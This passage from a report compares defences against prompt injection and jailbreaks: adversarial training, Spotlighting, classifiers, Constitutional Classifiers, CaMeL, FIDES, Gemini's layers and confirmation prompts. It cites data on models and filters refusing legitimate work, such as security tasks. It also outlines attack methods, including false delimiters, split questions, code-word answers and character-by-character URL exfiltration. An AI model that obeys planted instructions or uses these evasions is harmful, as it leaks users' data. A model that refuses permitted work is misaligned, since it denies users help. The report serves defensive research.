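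- How many scenarios were there? Anthropic reported a rate of 0% for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* noted, but even if those were a random sample, the true share of scenarios that fail could be as high as 2.3%.
- What did the defence do to ordinary work? The seller should report false positives, delays and failed tasks for the same configuration that produced the low attack rate. A product that refuses to send any email would score perfectly.
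- Who ran the test, and can anyone repeat it? Microsoft released the LLMail-Inject attacks and most of its defences, so others can check the analysis, but it kept its commercial classifier private.

If the seller can't answer, the buyer can run a small version of the exercise. The buyer could list five things the assistant must never do, then have two people spend a week trying to make it do them, using a test mailbox and invented confidential data. They would probably miss attacks that a program like GPT-Red would find, but they would be testing the buyer's own tools and permissions, which the seller's score doesn't cover.

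## Training models and adding filters to resist attacks

When testers find an attack that works, a company can train the model to resist it or add a filter to catch it. Large suppliers usually do both. These defences make attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out, and they also affect harmless requests, which are nearly all of the requests a product receives.

### Adversarial training

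Adversarial training means attacking a model while it is still learning and teaching it the right response to each attack. Researchers developed the method largely on image classifiers. For each labelled picture, the training program searches for the small change to the pixels that most increases the model's error. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the altered picture its correct label. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average error L(θ, x, y) small, where x is a picture and y is its label. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of

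max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over every change δ no larger than ε

where ε is a limit small enough that a person would hardly notice the change. Searching for the worst δ takes several extra passes through the model for every picture, which accounts for much of the expense that Raff and colleagues warned about.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Compared with normal training, it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3% but raised accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8%.

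Attacks on a language model are pieces of text, and nobody can search every possible wording, so developers collect attacks from red teams and attacking programs. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude for its browser agent. During training, the model is shown instructions planted in simulated web pages and is rewarded for identifying them and refusing to comply, even if they sound official or urgent. The reward presumably also depends on finishing the user's task, because a model rewarded only for refusing would learn to refuse web pages altogether. OpenAI's retraining loop for Atlas works on the same principle, with a program supplying the attacks.

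Suppliers publish much less about the drawbacks of this training. Anthropic didn't report whether the agent had become worse at ordinary browsing when it announced the browser results. With language models, the drawback is often a needless refusal rather than a wrong label. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported better resistance to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6. On cyber-related tests in its coding product, Claude Code, the new model refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Those tests measured how the model treats its own user's requests, so they are only indirect evidence of the drawbacks of training against injections.

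### Spotlighting

A business that buys its model usually can't train it this way, but it controls the text it sends. Microsoft's Spotlighting changes untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request, and adds a standing instruction not to obey anything in the changed text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a standard code such as base64, which capable models can read.

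The researchers tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. The table shows their results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, summarising documents.

| Form | How "Please send the invoice" reaches the model | Attack success rate | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Please send the invoice | 50% to 60% | None |
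| Delimiting | << Please send the invoice >> | About half as high | Not reported |
| Datamarking | Please^send^the^invoice | 3.1% | No loss on four language benchmarks |
| Encoding | UGxlYXNlIHNlbmQgdGhlIGludm9pY2U= | 0.0% | Much worse answers |

Simply telling this model to ignore instructions in the document had almost no effect. Datamarking worked less well when the model answered questions about a document. Attacks still succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the more capable GPT-4.

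Hines and colleagues summarise their result as a fall in the attack success rate from more than 50% to below 2%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding got the rate below 2% on both tasks, and it also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. GPT-4 read encoded text well enough to do most tasks normally. The researchers therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models, and datamarking as a minimum for the rest. Encoding text in base64 also makes it about a third longer.

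Each form also has practical weaknesses. An attacker who learns the delimiters can write a false end marker and place instructions after it. Microsoft now describes using a randomised delimiter, which is harder to guess. For datamarking, Hines and colleagues suggest a character that Unicode reserves for private use, so that the software can strip any copies an attacker has added. They warn that datamarking may not suit some inputs, such as computer code.

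Researchers disagree about why Spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues say that its changes to the text give the model a continuous signal of where the text came from. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. They concluded that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger an injection, and that it would probably fail against attacks in some languages. If they are right, an attacker who finds wording that still works with the markers inserted can get past the defence, even though the model has been told which text is untrusted. The near-zero rates in the table come from a fixed test using variations on one simple attack, so they don't show how well Spotlighting would resist attackers who adapt to it.

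### Where classifiers sit and what they do

With Spotlighting, the model still reads the planted instruction, but a classifier can stop the text before it reaches the model. Microsoft sells a classifier called Prompt Shields to companies that build applications on its Azure cloud. The application sends the user's prompt and any outside documents to Prompt Shields, which checks the prompt for jailbreaks and the documents for planted instructions. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear.

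In 2025, Microsoft added a preview version of Spotlighting to Prompt Shields. In Microsoft's example, a document contains a line of customer policy followed by an order to reveal an API key (a password that one program uses to access another). The service returns the suspicious sentence with a risk level and a reason. The developer decides whether the application blocks the document or sends it to a person for review. Alerts can also go to the Defender security software, where analysts can compare them with other signs of an attack.

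The harm from a false positive depends partly on what the application does after a detection. If an email assistant drops a flagged message, the user may never see a real enquiry from a customer. If it removes only the suspicious sentence, the user and the model can both still read the rest, which may contain a second instruction from the attacker. Anthropic's browser classifiers scan all untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and a detection changes how Claude behaves. The agent might then continue the task more cautiously, which would make a false alarm less disruptive than a block.

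A second classifier can check what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes one that compares each proposed action, such as opening a new website or typing into a page, with the user's original request and blocks the action if they don't match. This can work even against attacks with new wording, because the attacker still needs the agent to do something the user didn't ask for. It is probably less effective when the request is vague, such as "sort out my trip to Madrid", because many actions could plausibly match.

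Microsoft says in *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* that Prompt Shields produces fewer false positives because it considers context, but doesn't give a rate. Most teams that tried one version of the LLMail-Inject task eventually got past Microsoft's text classifier, so the classifier can't be the only protection for an assistant with access to confidential mail.

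### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic's November 2025 test of its Chrome extension is unusual because it gives separate figures for the model and the filters. The adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and each percentage in the table is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
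| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards, from the extension's first preview, did very little for Opus 4.5. The difference between 8.0% and 7.6% is small enough to be chance. The new safeguards cut the attack success rate by at least 80% for every model, while switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without safeguards cut it by about 42%. In this test, improving the filters helped more than choosing the most resistant model.

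The 1.4% is the share of attack attempts that succeeded. Anthropic didn't publish the share of environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts succeeded, which would be a better measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. Anthropic built both the attacker and the defences, and it didn't report how many harmless pages the new filters flagged or how much they slowed the agent. The same model did much worse against the strong Gray Swan attacks that The Decoder reported.

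Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has results from a newer browser test. The test used attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each, and ran the models inside Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. The rates therefore can't be compared directly with those from 2025. The safeguards were a setting called auto mode, which combines probes that inspect incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These are the results with extended thinking, Anthropic's reasoning mode.

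| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Environments breached without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

The 0.08% for Opus 4.8 is a single success in 1,290 attempts. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded about four times as often against Opus 5 (about 48 successes in 11 environments) as against Sonnet 5 (about 12 in nine). For a company worried about one determined attacker, the two models are probably similar, because attackers breached almost as many environments with Sonnet 5.

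The models ranked differently on the same system card's indirect injection benchmark covering coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5, close to the rate for Opus 5, and 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 therefore did well on this benchmark despite doing badly in the browser. Resistance learned in one setting evidently doesn't carry over fully to others, so a builder should look for results from a product like its own.

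The benefit of filters also varied. On coding tasks, probes reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. When the model operated a computer through its screen, they reduced it only from 7.14% to 5.11%. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded less than 0.6% of the time on both kinds of task, even without probes. However, Anthropic had developed the attacker in the coding test against earlier models, so one developed against Opus 5 might have succeeded more often.

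Anthropic's browser test compared no safeguards with the full set. Everyone who uses Claude Cowork has the probes, but not everyone uses auto mode, and the test doesn't show how well the probes alone protect users. Low averages can also hide an attack that usually works. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of tries. Anthropic responded that the product was working as designed.

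### Why most alerts can be false

Anthropic's results don't include how many harmless pages and actions the filters blocked. That number matters because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic. Suppose a company's filter checks 10 million documents a day, of which 100 are malicious. If it catches 95% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be for real attacks.

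In general, if a share q of documents is malicious, and the filter catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

cq / (cq + f(1 − q))

When q is one in 100,000, even a small f produces far more false alerts than true ones. For half the alerts to be real, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless document in 105,000. A vendor's test can easily hide this problem if it uses as many malicious documents as harmless ones. With 1,000 of each, the vendor would expect the same filter to produce 950 true alerts and one false one, and could honestly report that 99.9% of the alerts were correct.

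False alerts also cost money. At two minutes each, checking 10,095 alerts would take about 336 hours, or a day's work for 42 people. If the company blocked every flagged document without checking, someone whose assistant read 100 documents a day would lose a harmless one about every ten days. That might be tolerable for web pages, but probably not for a law firm's incoming mail.

A classifier gives each document a score, and the company treats documents that score above a threshold as attacks. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more attacks through. The company can also run a filter that takes little compute on every document, then a more accurate one on only the documents the first flags. The rates in this table are invented too.

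| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless documents flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Higher threshold (80% caught, 0.01% false positives) | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Lower threshold (99% caught, 1% false positives) | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Lower threshold, then a second filter | 94 | 2,000 | 4.5% |

The last row assumes that the second filter catches 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless documents. That false positive rate is deliberately high because the second filter receives only documents that the first has already flagged as suspicious. Even so, the staged system catches almost as many attacks as the original filter and produces a fifth as many false alerts.

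Running the filters in stages also saves computing. If the second filter uses 30 times as much computing per document as the first, running it on every document would take 300 million units a day. Running the first filter on every document and the second only on the 1% that the first flags would take about 13 million. The drawback is that any attack the first filter misses never reaches the second.

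### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports both the benefits and the drawbacks of this kind of filter, used against jailbreaks rather than planted instructions. One classifier checks what the user writes and another checks the model's answer. Their main purpose is to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

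The "constitution" is a written list of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. It might allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to generate many example prompts and answers from this list, translated some into other languages and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trained the classifiers on these examples. To reduce false positives, it also trained them on harmless requests from a contractor. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can revise the list and generate new training data.

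In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the success rate was 86% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a demonstration version answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, the 339 participants who got an answer to at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it in total. Four got answers to all eight, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across the questions.

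Later testing revealed a weakness in checking the two sides of a conversation separately. Attackers could split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such jailbreaks also made the model less capable, reducing Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The researchers still considered the weakness serious, because the difference between the two scores suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's abilities less.

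Their first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the question together with the answer as the model writes it. It took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier in front that passed on only about 10% of traffic. In the final version, a probe does the first check instead. A probe is a simple formula that turns numbers the model has already computed while writing into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The researchers estimate that, for an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

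When a probe scores an answer in progress, one high score can cut off a harmless reply. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a refusal. In an early comparison, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The final system uses the probe to send about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, then combines both scores to make the decision.

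The researchers compared the versions by how many serious vulnerabilities testers found. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
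| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The evidence that it stops more attacks is weaker, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the old system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but even at that rate they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of work. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the staged version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

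Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic said at the time was not statistically significant. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, their version of the old system refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the improvement closer to a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the staged version without a probe.

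The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifiers ran in the background without affecting users. It counts every exchange the system would have refused, including any it should have refused, so the false positive rate can't be higher than that. One refusal in 2,000 is a small inconvenience for most users, but the refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly. A chemistry teacher or a virologist will probably get far more of them than someone planning a holiday.

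Refusals have remained a commercial problem for Anthropic. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the company said Fable 5.1 was meant to address customer feedback, including feedback about safeguards. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (Goel, November 2026) reports the company's statement that Fable 5.2's cybersecurity and biology safeguards were as robust as before and blocked harmless work less often. The article gives no rates for either claim. Fable 5.2 still blocks most cybersecurity tasks, so security professionals who want help with them have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

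## Limiting the damage when an attack gets through

Training and filters miss some attacks, so Microsoft and Google design their assistants assuming that some injections will succeed. Microsoft compares this to how software companies handle memory errors. Engineers can't find them all before release, so they add protections that make the remaining ones hard to exploit. For an assistant, the protections limit what it can read, send and do.

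### Restricting data, links, code and passwords

An attacker can't use an injection to steal a file that the assistant can't open. Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot can label sensitive files and set a policy that stops Copilot from summarising them. This defence is deterministic, but it protects only correctly labelled files, and Copilot can't help with those files. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* also recommends giving an agent each permission only when it needs it and removing it after use. That leaves an attacker less to exploit, but many injections arrive in the email the agent is working on, when the permissions are active.

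A browser normally stops a page on one site from reading data on another, but a browser agent that reads both pages can carry data between them. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports a successful theft of this kind from ChatGPT Atlas. It also reports that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions, provided that an injection succeeded. Google's response, Agent Origin Sets, limits Chrome's agent to sites relevant to the task, according to 9to5Google. An agent comparing flight prices would then have no access to the user's bank. The limit helps less when the user asks the agent to book a hotel that a friend recommended by email, because the agent needs both the mailbox and the hotel's site.

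Companies also block the routes by which data leaves. Microsoft took steps to stop its products from producing certain untrusted links, as it had with images. Deciding which addresses to trust is difficult, because a short list of approved sites would block much of the web or produce constant warnings. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) introduces a different check. According to Stan Ventures, the agent automatically loads an address only if that exact address is already in a separate index of the public web, which has no access to users' conversations. If a hijacked model composes a new address containing the user's passport number, that address won't be in the index. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that the product then either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the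 agent to try another way.

This check still allows small leaks. An attacker could publish pages in advance, one for each character, and have the agent spell out a secret by visiting them in order. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests that the agent should not load the same address twice in a session, which would make this harder but not impossible. It also warns that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and so leave it out of new features. Blocks on particular routes can also fail, as the EchoLeak and ReLeak attacks showed. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode blocks more routes at once.

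A company can have its agent run code on an isolated machine, so that malicious code can't reach the user's computer. The code can still misuse any files that the task requires on the isolated machine, and can send them out if that machine has unrestricted internet access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new capability.

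Passwords need different treatment, because an agent may have to sign in to a website to do its job. If the product hands the browser to the user to sign in, the model never sees the password, so an attacker can't use an injection to steal it. But the agent then continues in the signed-in session, so an attacker could still use an injection to misuse the account. The handover also interrupts the task, which is a problem if the user is away.

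### An electricity bill in Gemini

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, published in November 2026, follows one request through a product that combines these restrictions with filters. A user has received an electricity bill for $389 and asks Gemini to find out why, using the utility's website and old statements in the mailbox. The mailbox might also contain a fake promotional email with hidden instructions to send personal details to an outside link.

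Gemini opens the utility's website in a browser on an isolated cloud machine. At the sign-in page, it hands the live browser to the user, who signs in and hands it back. Gemini then collects the emails and statements. Classifiers scan them for injections before the planner (the model that decides what to do next) reads them. If they miss the fake promotion, checks on the model itself look for signs of an injection and are meant to keep it treating the email as information only. If the model follows the email's instructions anyway, fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses it can open or send data to.

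Gemini writes and runs scripts to compare the statements with the hours when electricity is expensive. A component called Policy Guardian inspects each command, file edit and script before it runs. Fixed rules let routine commands through quickly, and a language model judges ambiguous or risky ones against the user's request and the session history. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user, or send comments back so that the planner tries a safer method. In Google's example, the scripts show that the heat pump has been starting around 4 p.m., in the middle of the peak period.

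Gemini can compare tariffs and draft a message to the utility company without asking the user. Before it changes anything on a website or in a connected app, the Action Safety Agent compares the proposed action with the original request and the steps so far. If the action has a real-world impact, it asks the user to confirm, even if they previously chose "Always allow" for that site.

| Layer | Type | How an attack could still succeed |
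|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Deterministic | Code misuses the files that the task needs |
| Classifiers before the planner | Probabilistic | The injection has unfamiliar wording |
| Checks on the model | Probabilistic | The model follows the email anyway |
| Outbound link rules | Deterministic | Data leaves through a permitted address or another tool |
| Policy Guardian | Deterministic rules, probabilistic judge | A harmful command looks like part of the task |
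| Action Safety Agent | Probabilistic | It takes a serious action for a minor one and doesn't ask |
| User signs in | Deterministic for the password | The attack misuses the account after sign-in |

Google calls only the link rules and Policy Guardian's fixed rules deterministic; the other labels here are based on its descriptions. The deterministic parts protect fairly well against secret links and obviously destructive commands. They protect less well against an injection that gets Gemini to change something in the utility account, because a model decides whether the change fits the request and whether to ask the user about it.

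Google gives no failure rates for the layers, individually or combined, and doesn't say how often they stop harmless tasks or how much time they add. Its red teams planted injections in documents, emails and web pages before the launch, but the post doesn't include their success rate. Outsiders can therefore judge the design, which seems sensible, but not how safe Gemini is.

If a model that approves actions reads the planted text, the text might fool it too. In Chrome, Google uses a separate model called the User Alignment Critic, which receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. If the critic rejects an action, the planning model has to revise its plan, and after repeated failures the user takes over. The critic can still misjudge an action, but a web page can't give it instructions directly. Google says the critic was partly inspired by the dual-LLM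 pattern and CaMeL, two earlier designs that apply the same separation much more strictly.

### Writing the plan before reading the email

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between a privileged language model that can use tools but sees only the user's request, and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model can tell the software to display "summary 1" without reading what the quarantined model wrote in it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection then can't add an action to the plan and can only make an answer wrong.

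An attacker may only need the assistant to give a wrong answer, as Google DeepMind researchers pointed out when they introduced CaMeL in 2025. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker has planted text in the notes to get the assistant to use a different address. The steps below are based on Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

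1. The privileged model reads the request, but not the notes, and writes a short program. The program opens the notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, opens the notes and tags their contents with where they came from and who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the attacker's address. The interpreter requires an email address here, and the attacker has supplied one.
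4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted because it came from the notes.
5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that the recipient must be a known contact. The attacker isn't, so it asks the user to approve the message.

With two models and no tags, the assistant would have sent the document to the attacker. CaMeL prevents this without recognising the injection. But if Bob had recently changed jobs and the notes contained his real new address, the interpreter would have asked the user about that too. Somebody also has to write and update the policies, which the CaMeL researchers acknowledged as a burden.

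The guarantee covers the system's actions but not its answers. If the user only wants a summary of the notes, an injection can still falsify it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) adds that when a quarantined model drafts a reply to an email, an attacker could get it to hide private data in the draft, or a new injection aimed at the recipient. If the program's actions depend on a secret, someone who sees which action it took can learn a little about the secret, unless the tags also cover the program's choices.

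Planning in advance suits some tasks much better than others. The privileged model has to write a program that handles each tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of what every tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats writing these descriptions as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools. Operating a computer through its screen is harder to plan, because the program has to allow for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about five calls and 52 lines for the simpler tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

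### Labelling data as the agent works

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent decide each step as it goes. The software gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If R(x) and R(y) are the sets of people allowed to read x and y, then only the people in both sets may read a text based on both:

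R(xy) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against fixed policies. One policy might forbid consequential actions that untrusted data has influenced. Another might allow a message to be sent only if every recipient has permission to read its contents.

If these policies were applied naively, an email assistant could no longer send anything after its planner read one message from a stranger, because everything the planner did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name and shows the planner only the name. If a task requires a fact from the text, the planner can query a quarantined model, and the software can restrict the answer to a fixed form.

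For example, a user might ask the assistant to look through the last three emails and, if one requests a meeting, add it to the calendar. The quarantined model first outputs only a yes or no for whether any email requests a meeting. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants, then passes them to the calendar without reading them. A planted email might add a false meeting, but it could hardly turn the request into a bank transfer, because it can influence the planner only through that yes or no.

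### How many tasks the protected agents complete

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Enforcing the policies reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 without protection to zero. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when they were not under attack.

| Simulated setting | No protection | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
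|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The researchers say FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but both agents were working under the policies. FIDES's completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's, which is hard to reconcile with the "modest loss in utility" in their conclusion. A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and models have improved a great deal since then.

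Some of the failures were intentional. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, and the policy can't distinguish this from an injection. A company that wants its assistant to pay bills from emailed invoices can keep the guarantee only if a person approves each payment.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company labelling its own data doesn't know where attackers will plant text. The researchers also excluded a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, including some Slack messages that their policies allowed.

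Other research teams have reported weaker results for CaMeL than its inventors, who wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing design. The paper doesn't give a figure for an unprotected agent in the same test, though Costa and colleagues' unprotected agent completed between 70% and 99% of tasks in each setting of the same benchmark. The competing team had to adapt CaMeL to run the test, and missing descriptions of tool outputs could have lowered CaMeL's score.

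CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds without a defence. CaMeL also used more than ten times as many input tokens. *CapLite* (2026), which tested agents built on small language models, found a smaller increase in token use, from 28,000 to 93,700 per task. In that test, 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

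A company might prefer a weaker defence that leaves the product more useful. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 2.5% with CaMeL and 7.5% with a detector called PromptArmor. But the agent completed 27.5% of tasks with CaMeL and 90% with PromptArmor. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test cases. If so, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. The attacks also came from a fixed set, which tends to favour detectors over designs that don't depend on recognising an attack.

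### Use in commercial products

Microsoft has put FIDES into software that customers can use, but only as an experiment. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The post describes an agent that sorts public bug reports, one of which contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and publish it as a comment. The agent may be fooled into opening the file, but the software labels the contents private and blocks the agent from posting them publicly.

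Developers have to turn this protection on and label their own data sources. If they forget to label a tool, the software treats its output as trusted and public, so the mistake weakens the protection without causing a visible error. Microsoft asked developers whether it should make the default stricter.

According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, also has experimental support for FIDES. It is off unless the user turns it on, and it has policies for only some of the tools that connect the agent to GitHub. Chrome's critic is in a product for the general public, but it uses only part of the idea and still relies on a model's judgement. As of November 2026, no major company appears to have announced a general-purpose assistant that runs on the full CaMeL design, probably because the design completes fewer tasks and adds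 delay.

Developers can also set FIDES to ask for the user's approval when it would otherwise block an action. This recovers some of the lost tasks, but the guarantee then depends on how carefully the user checks each request.

### Whether people read confirmation prompts

A confirmation prompt stops an attack if the user reads it, can see what is wrong and says no. Microsoft uses one in Outlook, where Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it. OpenAI's link check gives the user a good chance of noticing an attack, because it shows the information that would be sent. Someone who asked for holiday ideas and sees a passport number in the prompt will probably refuse.

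Many prompts are much less informative. A coding agent may ask for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but could do anything, depending on what the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 user reports about agents that work with files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt didn't include enough information for the user. In 80, the agent had acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

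*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people catch a dangerous request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

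The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of the prompts with the classifier. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of the commands, and people would have to be several times more careful at work for prompts to be a reliable defence. By Anthropic's figures, the testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

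Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That is weaker evidence, because most of the requests are probably harmless and should be approved. Smaller studies support the idea that habit plays a part. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied a related task, reviewing code written by agents. As 400 reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer detailed comments, while approval of code written by people fell in the same projects.

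### Asking less often

Companies have responded mainly by reducing the number of prompts. The simplest method is an "Always allow" button, but it also removes the prompt when an attacker exploits that permission. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created rules that let the agent run code in a language such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Narrower permissions are safer. In *Options, Not Clicks*, users of an experimental system could set limits such as allowing email only to addresses at their own company, and they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts.

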